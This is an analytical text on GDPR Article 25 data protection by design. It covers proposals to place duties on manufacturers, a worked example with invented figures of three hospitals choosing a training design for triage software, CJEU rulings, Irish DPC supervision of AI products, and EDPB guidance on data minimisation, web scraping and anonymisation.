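The Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK), the conference of Germany's independent data protection authorities, wants the law to apply to the companies that make the design decisions. The DSK's *DSGVO-Reform* (2025), a resolution of 12 December, argues that Article 25 of the GDPR is in substance aimed at manufacturers, importers and suppliers but legally binds only those who use the products. The DSK first proposed a change in 2019. The German chancellor and the heads of the state governments backed the idea eight days before the resolution, when they adopted manufacturer responsibility as a goal.

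The practical reason is that small and medium-sized companies often cannot get the makers of the products they use to comply with data protection law, yet carry the legal responsibility alone, as Meike Kamp, then chair of the DSK, explained in its *Datenschutzkonferenz macht Reformvorschläge für die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung* (2025).

The DSK's resolution *Stellungnahme zum Digital Fitness Check* (10 March 2026) describes the proposed duty in more detail. It would build on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software, which already requires manufacturers to follow secure development processes and limit the data their products use. The DSK wants to bring this model into the GDPR and extend it to all the principles in Article 5(1). Makers would issue declarations of conformity, which customers could use to show their own compliance. Makers would also supply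 information for customers' records of processing and impact assessments, in standard form where possible, so that customers would only have to adapt it to their own situation. Certificates for products could follow later.

The German consumer federation vzbv has turned the idea into draft legislation. Its *Digital Omnibus* (2026) proposes a new paragraph in Article 24 of the GDPR that would require manufacturers to design products so that controllers and processors can comply "without having to make disproportionate modifications". Manufacturers would also have to supply, on request, the information customers need for their records and for reporting data breaches. Another paragraph would make a manufacturer liable to its customers and to the people concerned for damage it wholly or partly causes.

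This draft defines the duty precisely but is weak on public enforcement. The GDPR's provision on fines covers breaches of Article 25 but not of Article 24, and the authorities' powers to order changes apply mainly to controllers and processors. The vzbv's amendments on manufacturers leave both unchanged, so patients could sue the maker of a badly designed triage system, but the supervisory authority probably could not fine that maker. The liability clause is very broad because, unlike the existing rule for controllers, it refers to damage caused by a maker's "act or omission" without requiring a breach of the GDPR.

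### Cost, overlapping rules and unforeseen uses

A duty on makers would cost money, and even small software companies would have to pay for documentation and tests. In its December resolution, the DSK replied that makers would face no substantial additional duties because most of the duties already follow from the Cyber Resilience Act. That is too optimistic, because the Act is mainly about security and does not implement some of the principles in Article 5(1), such as fairness and purpose limitation. It also excludes medical devices, which have their own safety rules, so it might not cover the triage software at all. In its March resolution, the DSK asks for more than the Act requires and does not repeat the claim about cost.

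Comparing the cost to makers with the cost to their customers is more convincing. If 500 hospitals each spent 20 hours finding out how the triage system stores its inputs, they would spend 10,000 hours on a question the vendor could answer once. A duty on makers would move some of this work to the vendor, which already has the information. The vendor would probably pass its costs on in the price, but the total cost should still be lower for a widely sold product. For software with two or three customers, the saving may be too small to justify a formal declaration.

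Makers could also object that they already face enough product rules. The triage vendor may have to comply with the AI Act and medical device law, and it faces claims under product liability law if its software causes harm. The DSK answers that its proposal would bring the GDPR into line with the newer laws, which place duties at the start of the supply chain. Aligning the laws is a good reason for a shared set of documents, but not for another separate declaration. The AI Act already requires providers of high-risk systems to state that the system complies with the GDPR, and a duty on makers would clarify what that statement means. The duty would add more for ordinary office software, which needs no such statement.

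The objection about unforeseen uses is harder to answer. Data minimisation and storage limitation depend on a purpose, and the developer of a general-purpose model cannot know whether a customer will use it to sort patients or write advertisements. Requiring the developer to choose the right storage period for both would make little sense. The vzbv's wording largely avoids this problem because the maker would only have to make compliance possible, which it could do with an adjustable deletion period, an option to switch off logging and an honest description of the training data. The DSK's demand that all the principles apply fully to makers is more vulnerable to the objection, unless the legislature limits it to uses the maker intends or can reasonably foresee.

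As drafted, the vzbv's amendment might also apply to a volunteer who publishes the weights of a small model. The vzbv takes its definition of a manufacturer from the EU's Product Liability Directive, which excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. However, that exclusion is in a separate article that the amendment does not refer to. If the legislature did not intend the duty to cover such volunteers, it would need to add an exception.

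### What the EU institutions have proposed

Kamp criticised the Commission's Data Omnibus proposal for placing no duty on makers. In November 2026, Rijo wrote that EU legislators were trying to close the gap left by recital 78. Judging by the 2026 texts, they may close only part of it.

The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) briefly summarises the draft and mentions safeguards for individuals' rights and automated decisions, but no duty for makers. The draft may still contain an amendment to Article 25 that this short summary omits. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not* reports that the draft also left some issues open because the political groups disagreed. A proposal on makers could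 therefore still follow.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text that its presidency circulated on 21 May 2026, contains a narrower change. It would replace "the controller" with "the controller and the processor" in the first two paragraphs of Article 25. A new recital 39a explains that processors would have to apply data protection by design and by default to the services they offer, as far as this relates to their own GDPR obligations. Controllers would remain solely responsible for deciding purposes and means. The May text was a working draft, and the Council may have changed this passage before announcing its final position in October in its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

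The change would meet the DSK's secondary demand to extend the default duty to processors, and would also extend the design duty to them. It would not meet the main demand, because a maker is not a processor unless it handles personal data for a customer. A company that answers prompts through an interface would therefore have its own duty under Article 25 for that service. A vendor that never runs its software would not have this duty, nor would a publisher of open weights when others use its model.

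If the company hosted the triage system and processed patients' details for the hospitals, the Council's text would bind the company directly. If it sold the hospitals the same software to run on their own servers, only the hospitals would have to comply with Article 25 when using it, even though the company had made the same design choices.

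## Choosing appropriate measures and proving that they work

Article 25(1) of the GDPR requires "appropriate" measures and lists the factors a controller must take into account, but it contains no method for choosing them. The hospitals and the software company, as joint controllers, could work through it in seven steps:

1. Describe the processing: which data, about whom, for what purpose, who receives them and for how long.
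2. List what could go wrong for patients, and estimate how likely and how serious each problem is.
3. List measures that could prevent or reduce those problems.
4. Compare the measures by available technology, cost, circumstances and risk.
5. Choose, and write down why.
6. Measure whether the chosen measures have the intended effect.
7. Review the choice at fixed intervals and whenever the technology, the use or the risks change.

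A team should identify the risks before choosing measures, because one that starts from a favourite technique tends to find only the risks that technique addresses.

### What the factors mean

The European Data Protection Board makes effectiveness the central requirement. A measure can be anything from advanced software to basic staff training, but it has to suit the principle it is meant to implement. Encrypting the triage records, for example, does not contribute to data minimisation.

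The factors in Article 25(1) help a controller judge which measures meet that standard, and the EDPB says that none of these factors is a goal in itself.

The EDPB's guidelines place the "state of the art" above generally accepted practice and below current scientific research, using a scale that a footnote takes from the German Federal Constitutional Court's 1978 Kalkar decision. It is the level of the most effective product or service already on the market. A hospital therefore cannot defend a weak design by pointing out that everyone else uses it, but it does not have to adopt a technique that exists only in research papers. The level rises over time, so a measure that was once adequate can become inadequate. The same test applies to organisational measures such as training and internal policies, because careless staff can make good technology ineffective.

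Cost includes staff time as well as money. Controllers need not spend a disproportionate amount when a cheaper measure is also effective. However, the EDPB treats cost only as a factor in deciding how to protect people, and the processing must comply with the principles whatever that costs. If the hospitals cannot afford any effective design, they have to change the project or drop it.

The nature of the processing means its inherent features, such as the use of health data or automated decisions. The scope of the processing is its size and range, and the purpose is what the controller wants to achieve. The context includes what people expect. For example, emergency patients rarely choose their hospital, and few would expect a software company to receive their records.

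The relevant risk is to people's rights, not to the hospital's budget or reputation. The controller has to ask what would happen to patients if it violated each principle. Checklists and standards can help, but the EDPB expects a separate assessment for each processing activity.

### A decision record for the three hospitals

Suppose the hospitals and the company compare three designs. In the first, the hospitals send the company complete records, including names. In the second, each hospital replaces names with codes, keeps the key, turns dates of birth into ages, removes free-text notes and sends the rest. In the third, called federated learning, the records stay in the hospitals, which send out only model updates.

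The three hospitals need to know how accurate each design would be, but they want to avoid pooling real records to find out. Hospital A can instead run a pilot on its own 6,000 records, setting aside 1,200 for testing and dividing the other 4,800 into three groups that stand in for the three hospitals. No record leaves the hospital, but the pilot still uses patient data and needs a legal ground.

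All the figures in this record are invented:

| | Pool identifiable records | Pool pseudonymised records | Leave records in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over two years, including staff time | €40,000 | €60,000 | €140,000 |
| Test patients given the right urgency level | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Chance that an intruder reaches the company's server | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Patients the intruder could identify | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
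| Expected number of patients identified | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Other risks | Company staff can read named health records | The company could reuse the records for other purposes | New software runs inside three hospital networks |

The expected number is the chance of an intrusion multiplied by the number of patients the intruder could identify, so for the first design it is 2% of 10,000, or 200. This makes the designs easy to compare but doesn't show that an intruder would probably either get nothing or expose thousands of people at once. The record should therefore also show likelihood and severity separately.

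The first design can be ruled out without any weighing because it sends patients' names to a triage model that does not need them. This violates data minimisation, and saving €20,000 does not justify it.

The other two designs are harder to choose between. Leaving the records in place costs €80,000 more than pseudonymisation and lowers the expected number of identified patients by nine. If pseudonymisation is effective here, the hospitals may choose it because it is cheaper. But the figure of 500 is only an estimate. If an intruder could recognise 4,000 patients from their age, arrival time and a rare diagnosis, the expected number would be 80, and few people would call the measure effective. A supervisory authority would want to know where the 500 came from, and the best answer is a test in which someone without the key tries to identify a sample of patients.

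The gap between 87.8% and 87.2% accuracy amounts to eight patients out of 1,200, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 1.9 points either way. So the pilot does not show whether on-site training is less accurate or equally accurate. It may also miss problems that arise when real hospitals record symptoms differently. If a larger test confirmed a loss of accuracy, the hospitals would have to take it seriously, since a wrong urgency level can harm a patient more than a data leak can.

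Suppose they decide to leave the records in place, because they could not show that pseudonymisation would protect patients with rare conditions. If hospital C cannot run the program securely by the start date, the other two will train without it.

An authority would probably accept that reasoning. It might also have accepted the opposite decision if the hospitals had tested pseudonymisation, found that it protected nearly everyone and recorded why the remaining risk did not justify another €80,000. Other arguments would be much less convincing:

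- "Pooling was the cheapest option." This treats cost as a reason to skip an effective measure.
- "Other AI companies pool their data." Common practice can fall short of the state of the art.
- "Recital 69 mentions on-site training." This does not show that the particular system protects these patients.

### Measuring the effect and reviewing the choice

The EDPB suggests that controllers choose performance indicators that show how well a measure achieves its aim. These can be numerical, such as error rates, fewer complaints or faster answers to people's requests, or they can be expert assessments. A controller may instead explain why it considers its measures effective. For a system that handles health data, an explanation without any test would be weak evidence that the measures work.

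The hospitals could use these indicators:

- The number of patient records that leave a hospital, according to monthly checks of network traffic. The target is zero.
- The number of patients, out of a sample of 200, whose details a hired tester can reconstruct from the updates. The target is also zero, and the tester repeats the attempt after every change to the program.
- The time between a patient's successful objection and the removal of that patient's record from further training. The target is ten days.

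Each of these indicators can show a bad result. "All staff have completed privacy training" is a poorer indicator because it counts an activity, and the figure could be 100% while records are leaking. The hospitals should also decide in advance how to respond to a bad result, for example by stopping model training until somebody has found the cause.

A newly published attack on model updates, an additional data field or a fourth hospital would each be a reason to reopen the record before its next regular review.

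### Who has to prove what in court

The Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with the burden of proof in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023). In July 2019 the media reported that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than six million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared that someone might misuse her data. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

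The CJEU held that the agency has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, because otherwise the right to compensation would lose much of its effect. But the court also held that a breach alone does not prove that the measures were inappropriate, because the GDPR requires controllers to manage risks, not to eliminate every one.

National courts must first identify the risks of a breach and its possible consequences, then examine whether the measures suited those risks. The controller has some discretion, but judges must examine what it did and how well that worked in practice, not just what it intended. They cannot require an expert's report in every case or treat one as conclusive. For example, a recent review by an independent authority could make a report unnecessary.

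The agency also could not escape liability merely because outsiders had carried out the attack, but it could by proving that no breach of its own duties had caused the damage. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Cybercrime* (2023), adds that fear of misuse alone can count as damage.

The commentary *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the ruling as the first specifically on those requirements. The ruling concerns Articles 5(2), 24 and 32 of the GDPR, not Article 25. But the same burden of proof very probably applies to data protection by design under Article 25, because the accountability duty in Article 5(2) covers all the data protection principles and Article 25(1) lists nearly the same factors as the security rule in Article 32(1).

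If a patient sued over details that leaked from a model update, the hospitals and the company would therefore have to produce the evidence about their design. A decision record from before the training would be much stronger evidence than an explanation they wrote after the leak. The patient would still have to show that the infringement caused damage. In *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras*, the case about the Lithuanian COVID-19 app, the court held that an authority may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement.

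### The link to the impact assessment

The decision record can serve as the core of the impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. That assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out measures to address them. These requirements largely match the first five steps. The GDPR expressly requires an impact assessment for large-scale use of health data, among other cases. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the controller must consult the supervisory authority before processing starts.

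Controllers whose processing does not require an impact assessment still need a risk assessment for Article 25, according to the EDPB, though it can be much shorter.

Low risk scores in an impact assessment offer little protection by themselves. *DPIA* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the football club FC Barcelona rated 14 of 17 risks as low and still received a fine under Article 35. The hospitals' "2%" and "500" would be just as weak if the assessment didn't record who estimated them and from what evidence.

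### Certificates and ISO 31700

A certificate counts as evidence under Article 25(3) of the GDPR only if a supervisory authority or the EDPB has approved its criteria. An accredited body or a supervisory authority then checks the processing against those criteria and issues the certificate for up to three years. Anyone who relies on a certificate should check its scope, since one that covers a company's storage of customer data is not evidence of how the company trains models.

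In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 31700-1, a standard on privacy by design for consumer goods and services. It contains 30 general requirements on matters such as assigning responsibility, assessing risks, testing privacy controls and planning for the end of a product's life. A company that follows the standard can show that its design process was orderly. The EDPB also accepts that recognised standards can indicate the state of the art, provided the controller checks that they suit its processing.

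Following the standard cannot show that a particular design is effective, because the standard does not specify which techniques to use or how much risk may remain. It is also not equivalent to holding an approved certificate under the GDPR. The triage system is outside the standard's main field because hospitals are not consumers, but the company could still use the standard's process.

### The penalty ceiling

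The maximum fine for violating Article 25 is €10 million or, for a business, 2% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. A software company with a turnover of €30 million could be fined up to €10 million, since 2% of its turnover is only €600,000. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €40 million.

A badly designed system often violates the principles in Article 5 as well, for which the maximum fine is twice as high, at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover. If the hospitals sent patients' names to the company without needing to, an authority could rely on both Article 5 and Article 25. Member states may exempt public bodies from fines, so a public hospital might face only an order to change or stop the processing, while the company could still be fined. Good design can also lower a fine for another violation, because authorities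 must consider the measures a controller took under Article 25 when setting the amount.

### What supervision of AI projects in Ireland has found

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead supervisory authority for many of the largest technology companies, which have their European headquarters there. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025. This supervision is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies present a product before launch, and DPC staff try to influence the design while it can still change.

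The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2026) reports that over five years it dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Most of these contacts led to recommendations. Deputy Commissioner Cathal Ryan said in a speech that AI accounts for 25% of the DPC's contacts with controllers, and that generative AI makes up 79% of that share (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*).

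Transparency was the most prominent problem, coming up in 72% of the DPC supervision team's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). "Decisions" here appears to mean recommendations to companies rather than formal rulings. The DPC's other main concern was how companies rely on "legitimate interests" to train models. This legal ground allows processing without consent if the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh the controller's. The DPC also says it secured improvements in data minimisation and the protection of children.

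The documentation faults were often basic. According to Woollacott, the DPC warned against privacy notices that are hard to find, do not address users, or belong to features that people do not use. Some companies had a reason for saying little, for instance because a fraudster who knows how a detection system works may be able to evade it. The DPC answered that telling people afterwards does not make up for failing to inform them before the processing starts.

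Some corrections were small. The DPC had concerns about transparency and storage periods in a chatbot from Etsy, an online marketplace. Etsy then added a link to its help centre and stated the storage periods in its privacy policy, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*.

After reviewing Meta's plan to train AI on European users' public posts, the DPC announced in May 2025 that Meta had given users longer notice and an easier way to object, and had added filters to its training data and outputs. The DPC also required Meta to report later on whether these safeguards worked, so the company had to measure their effects. In August 2024 the DPC had taken stronger action against X, going to the Irish High Court over the use of public posts to train its chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend the processing.

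These figures show what supervisors raised with companies, most of them large, and do not measure how common each fault is in AI generally. A recommendation is not a finding that a company broke the law. Transparency may rank so high partly because anyone can see that a notice is missing, whereas checking whether pseudonymisation works requires a technical test.

The Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), dated 4 December, that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents, other personalised tools and related model training.

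### Whether Article 25 is too vague for engineers

Engineers cannot program "integrate the necessary safeguards" the way they can program "delete inputs after 30 days". Bygrave criticised the legal language of Article 25 and argued that the article leaves the methods for reaching its goals unclear and gives engineers too little incentive to build in protection. In *The Trouble with Article 25 (and How to Fix It)*, Rubinstein and Good (2020) objected that Article 25 offers designers little help because it largely repeats the general principles. They wanted regulators to tie it to privacy engineering and to strong privacy-enhancing technologies.

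The usual argument against a fixed list of measures is that it would go out of date. Google researchers introduced the term "federated learning" in February 2016, about two months after negotiators had agreed on the text of the GDPR, so a list in the regulation would have left it out. Companies would also be tempted to stop thinking once they had ticked every item. The hospitals could pseudonymise all 10,000 records, as a list might require, and still leave a patient with a rare disease easy to recognise.

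This is a good argument against putting a list in Article 25, but not against authorities publishing more specific guidance and updating it. The EDPB accepts baselines and best practices as tools, and its guidelines give examples for each principle. However, they give no figure for how many patients an intruder may still be able to recognise before pseudonymisation stops being effective. No single number would suit every project, but engineers could compare their own results with worked examples that include figures.

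The vagueness also affects small organisations more than large ones. According to Arthur Cox, 498 of the DPC's 1,222 supervision contacts in 2025 concerned multinational technology companies. Those companies can discuss a design with a regulator before launch, while three hospitals with a modest budget may have to interpret Article 25 alone. More individual advice would require more staff. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* reports that the DPC's Dale Sunderland has said the authority needs both staff and technical expertise to keep up its work under the GDPR. Publishing decision records from past projects, with business secrets removed, would be a cheaper way to share what supervisors have accepted or rejected.

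## Deciding which personal data to train on

The three hospitals chose to keep their records on site, where the training program will read them. The hospitals and the software company must still decide which patients' records, and which details in them, the program may use. Data minimisation applies wherever the processing takes place, so they may use only the data the triage model needs.

### From the purpose to the deletion date

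Each choice depends on the one before it, so the order matters:

1. Define the purpose. "Improving emergency care" would justify almost any field. "Suggesting an urgency level when an adult arrives" excludes children's records and everything staff wrote later in the visit.
2. Ask whether the task needs personal data. The company can find programming errors with invented records, but it cannot learn from them how real symptoms relate to urgency.
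3. Fix the collection criteria. The hospitals settle on age, pulse, symptoms, known illnesses and urgency level, from the past five years.
4. Exclude sources. They leave out the psychiatric emergency unit, which uses a different urgency scale and keeps especially sensitive notes.
5. Filter the rest. Nurses sometimes type a relative's phone number into the symptom field, and a program can search for such numbers.
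6. Pseudonymise or anonymise what remains.
7. Set deletion dates. Each hospital might delete its training extract six months after the model's release, while keeping the medical files for as long as the law requires.

The hospitals can rarely settle the third step by argument alone, so they should measure how much additional records improve accuracy. In its pilot, hospital A could train the model on 600, 1,200, 2,400 and 4,800 records and test each version on the same 1,200 patients. Suppose accuracy rises from 84.0% to 86.3%, 87.5% and finally 88.0%. The last 2,400 records then made the model right about six more of the 1,200 patients, which may be chance. If accuracy were still rising steeply, the hospital would have a good reason to use more records.

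The hospital can also retrain the model with one field removed at a time. If accuracy stays the same without the "known illnesses" field, that field looks unnecessary. The hospital should still check the model's results separately for patients with rare illnesses, because ranking ten patients badly barely changes an average over 1,200.

### Whether machine learning can work with less data

Data minimisation can look incompatible with machine learning. A learning program finds patterns that nobody specified, so its developer cannot know in advance which data will matter and has a reason to collect everything.

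The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) state that data minimisation does not prohibit training on large volumes of data, provided the personal data in them are necessary. Developers can test whether a model gets worse without certain data, and researchers have done so.

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega and colleagues (2020) limited how many of each user's past ratings a recommendation system could use. They found that the average quality of recommendations need not fall much, but that it fell more for some users than for others. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) ranked the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million images, by how typical they were. Image classifiers trained without roughly the most typical fifth were almost as accurate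 as those trained on the full collection.

In *Data Minimization at Inference Time*, Tran and Fioretto (2023) reduced the attributes collected from each person, rather than the number of records, by requesting only details that could still change a trained model's prediction. In some tasks, people had to disclose as little as 10% of their details for the same accuracy. This supports shorter input forms, but not smaller training sets, because the model was trained on complete records.

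Large language models are the opposite case. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022) compared two models that took about the same amount of computing to train. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of knowledge, over seven percentage points higher than Gopher.

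The same study fitted a curve in which one part of a model's error is proportional to *D*<sup>−0.28</sup>, where *D* is the number of training tokens. Halving the data multiplies that part by 2<sup>0.28</sup>, or about 1.21, a serious loss, but removing 5% of the data multiplies it by (1/0.95)<sup>0.28</sup>, or about 1.014. So a developer who needs a great deal of text can still drop the pages that contain the most personal data with little increase in error, provided those pages are otherwise ordinary.

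Unusual examples help a model handle unusual cases, so removing them can reduce its accuracy. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports that removing the examples an image classifier had memorised hurt its accuracy more than removing the same number at random. In hospital data, patients with rare illnesses are the easiest to recognise, but their records are also the hardest to replace.

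The claim that data minimisation is incompatible with AI training is therefore too strong. For a narrow task such as triage, a developer can measure how much each field and each thousand records contribute. Almost any text might be useful to a general-purpose model, so minimisation there mainly means excluding types of personal data that add risk but little benefit. A smaller dataset is also not necessarily safer. *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (Ganesh, Tran, Shokri and colleagues, 2025) found a mismatch between the privacy people expect from minimisation and the privacy they get.

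### Scraping text from the web

Text from the web can contain any information about anyone, unlike hospital records, which have known fields. Suppose the company also wants to train a chatbot on web pages about symptoms and first aid, so that it can answer questions in the waiting room. Collecting such pages automatically is called web scraping.

The EDPB's guidelines cover private companies that scrape outside sources for generative AI or reuse data that others have scraped. The version used here is a consultation draft of 7 July 2026. It was open for comments until 30 October, so the final text may differ. The table lists the draft's data minimisation measures and the likely gaps in each.

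| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| *Before collection* | | |
| Consider synthetic data | Tasks that do not need real people's texts | Personal data that the generator itself retained |
| Define precise collection criteria | Topics and languages the chatbot does not need | Personal stories on pages that fit the criteria |
| Map the data and make an inventory | Risks the company can foresee for each source | Pages a crawler finds by following links |
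| Filter out unneeded categories, such as bank or location data | Data in separate folders or fields | The same facts in running text |
| Exclude types of website, such as networks used mainly by minors | Sources full of sensitive data | A child's post in a general forum |
| Exclude websites that oppose scraping by technical means | Sites whose operators object | People who object when the operator does not |
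| *During and after collection* | | |
| Filter by format | Phone and social security numbers | Names, nicknames and descriptions |
| Replace real data with synthetic data | Exposure of the original texts during training | Close copies of unusual texts |
| Anonymise or pseudonymise | Names and account handles | People whose story identifies them |

Website operators usually signal their opposition to scraping through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit, or through a CAPTCHA, a test meant to let in only humans.

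Measures taken before collection are generally more useful than filtering afterwards, because a company need not find and delete data it never copied. Filters also miss some personal data and remove some harmless pages. Suppose a company collects 10 million pages, and 100,000 of them contain health details about identifiable people. A filter that catches 95% of those pages leaves 5,000 in the dataset. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other pages, it discards 99,000 harmless pages, perhaps including good medical advice. The company should therefore read a random sample of both the kept and the discarded pages before it relies on the filter.

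The company also needs a legal ground. Consent is rarely practical because a scraper has no contact with the people concerned, so most developers rely on legitimate interests, the ground that also concerned the Irish regulator. Under the guidelines, the company's interest must be lawful, precise and real, the processing must be necessary for it, and it must be balanced against the interests of the people whose data is used. The processing is not necessary if synthetic or pseudonymised data would be equally effective and less intrusive.

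If people's interests outweigh the company's, extra safeguards can change the result. The EDPB suggests excluding pages behind a login, limiting the period covered, publishing an updated list of scraped sites, removing duplicate texts and letting people object before collection starts. In one of its examples, a company that collects voice recordings for a voice generator without further safeguards cannot rely on legitimate interests. In another, a developer would generally be able to rely on them because it uses only text that people have clearly made public themselves, limits what the model can reproduce and helps people exercise their rights.

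The EDPB says extra safeguards must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, yet excluding certain data and sources appears among both the data minimisation duties and the extra safeguards. It is safer for a company not to count the same exclusion as both.

### Sensitive data that slips through

The GDPR prohibits processing health data and other special categories of personal data unless an exception applies, and no filter will remove all such data. In IAPP's *EDPB discusses focuses in draft anonymization, AI web scraping guidelines*, Le Grand of the EDPB conceded that full assurance is difficult to reach whatever the safeguards.

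The EDPB's way out is *GC and Others* (2019), in which the Court of Justice applied the prohibition to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks similar reasoning can cover a scraper under four conditions:

- The processing resembles a search engine's in relevant respects.
- The company collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent it.
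- The company can hardly tell whether and how much sensitive data it is collecting.
- It does what it can to keep such data from spreading.

The last condition applies for as long as the model exists. The company must filter before collection, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds them, test whether anyone can extract them from the model, and monitor the outputs. The company would fail the second condition if it deliberately scraped a forum where patients discuss their illnesses. The hospitals cannot use this route for the triage model either, because they select health data on purpose.

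Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) credits the guidelines with recognizing that controllers may not know what data they have collected and that models cannot easily unlearn it. However, it argues that the requirements do not always account for these limits. The objection is reasonable because a company must prove that its measures work against data it may be unable to detect. Sampling partly addresses the problem, because a company that has checked 2,000 random pages can at least estimate how much personal data remains.

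### Where the French recommendations differ

France's supervisory authority, the CNIL, published its own AI development recommendations in stages, starting in 2024. For scraping, it asks for much the same measures as the EDPB, including precise criteria, filters and respect for sites that object.

The CNIL and the EDPB differ more on what people can expect. According to Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France*, the CNIL requires that people can reasonably expect what they publish to be reused. Relevant factors include how public the data are, what kind of site they come from and whether the site restricts scraping. The EDPB lists similar factors but weighs expectations as one element in the balance. If its final text keeps this approach, a company could in principle make up for weak expectations with strong safeguards, which would be harder under the CNIL's approach.

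The CNIL's recommendations also cover datasets that an organisation already holds, so they are more useful to the hospitals than the EDPB's scraping guidelines. They advise developers to test their design choices in a pilot study, and to separate data storage during development from later storage under tighter access, for example to maintain the system. The EDPB's guidelines recommend short storage and early deletion but give little guidance on when a training set is no longer needed.

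### Changing the record before training

Anna Berg is a fictional patient of hospital B. The table shows her record as the hospital holds it and after three kinds of processing. The synthetic record comes from a program that has learned the patterns in real records, so in theory it describes no real person.

| | Original | Pseudonymised | Generalised to anonymise | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
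| Name | Anna Berg | P-4417 | – | – |
| Age | Born 14 March 1951 | 75 | 70–79 | 72 |
| Arrival | 3 May 2026, 02:14 | 3 May 2026 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Pulse | 118 | 118 | 110–119 | 112 |
| Known illness | Acute porphyria | Acute porphyria | Metabolic disorder | Diabetes |
| Urgency level | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Pseudonymisation keeps nearly all the information the model can learn from, but it fails when the remaining details identify the patient. For example, a neighbour who saw Anna's ambulance on 3 May and knows she has porphyria can find her row without the key that links pseudonyms to names.

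Anonymisation has to prevent this for everyone in the dataset. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a consultation version, contain three tests. If the data pass all of them, the controller can safely treat them as anonymous:

- No Record Isolation: no combination of values is unique to one person. In an example from the law firm Freshfields, many employees work in finance and many leave after 8 p.m., but perhaps only one does both.
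- No Linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same person from elsewhere.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person that depends on that person's data.

If the data fail a test, the controller must then examine whether somebody could really identify a person, because failure alone does not establish this. The risk of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice.

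Anna's generalised row could pass the first test and fail the third. Suppose twelve patients share her age band and all have a metabolic disorder. Anyone who knows she is one of them then knows what kind of illness she has, without finding her row. Totals can fail too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company pays its six engineers a total of €550,000 a year, and the five in one team receive €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000.

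Generalising also removes detail that could be useful in training. The model can no longer distinguish a pulse of 111 from one of 119, and wider bands would protect Anna better but leave the model less to learn from.

Synthetic data avoid publishing real records, but the generator may reproduce a rare one. If Anna is the only patient in a hospital's data who is 75 and has porphyria, a synthetic patient with the same age, illness and pulse is a copy of her record. The EDPB describes a comparison that can detect such cases. The hospital generates one synthetic dataset from all its records and another from all except Anna's. If someone can infer her illness only from the first, the inference depends on her record. If they can infer it equally well from both, the inference comes from general patterns.

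The EDPB accepts a contractual clause against re-identification only as a supplement to technical measures, and does not treat it as equal to a legal prohibition. It also expects AI agents to make identification easier, so a dataset that is anonymous today may need to be tested again later. Anonymising is itself processing of personal data, so it needs a legal ground.

### When coded data are personal for the recipient

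If hospital B sends pseudonymised records to the company and keeps the key, the company may be unable to tell who P-4417 is. In *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P, 2025), the Court of Justice addressed the long-disputed question of whether the GDPR then applies to the company.

After the Spanish bank Banco Popular was put into resolution in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body for failing banks, had to decide whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. The SRB invited their comments, replaced names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found a violation, but the EU's General Court annulled that decision. In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU set aside the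 General Court's judgment, according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) summarises the main findings. The comments expressed personal opinions and therefore related to their authors. Depending on the context, coded data can be personal for the sender but anonymous for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying anyone. But the duty to inform people about the recipients of their data depends on the sender's position when it collects the data. The SRB could identify the authors, so it should have told them about Deloitte. Hospital B would likewise have to tell its patients about the company, even if the records were anonymous for the company.

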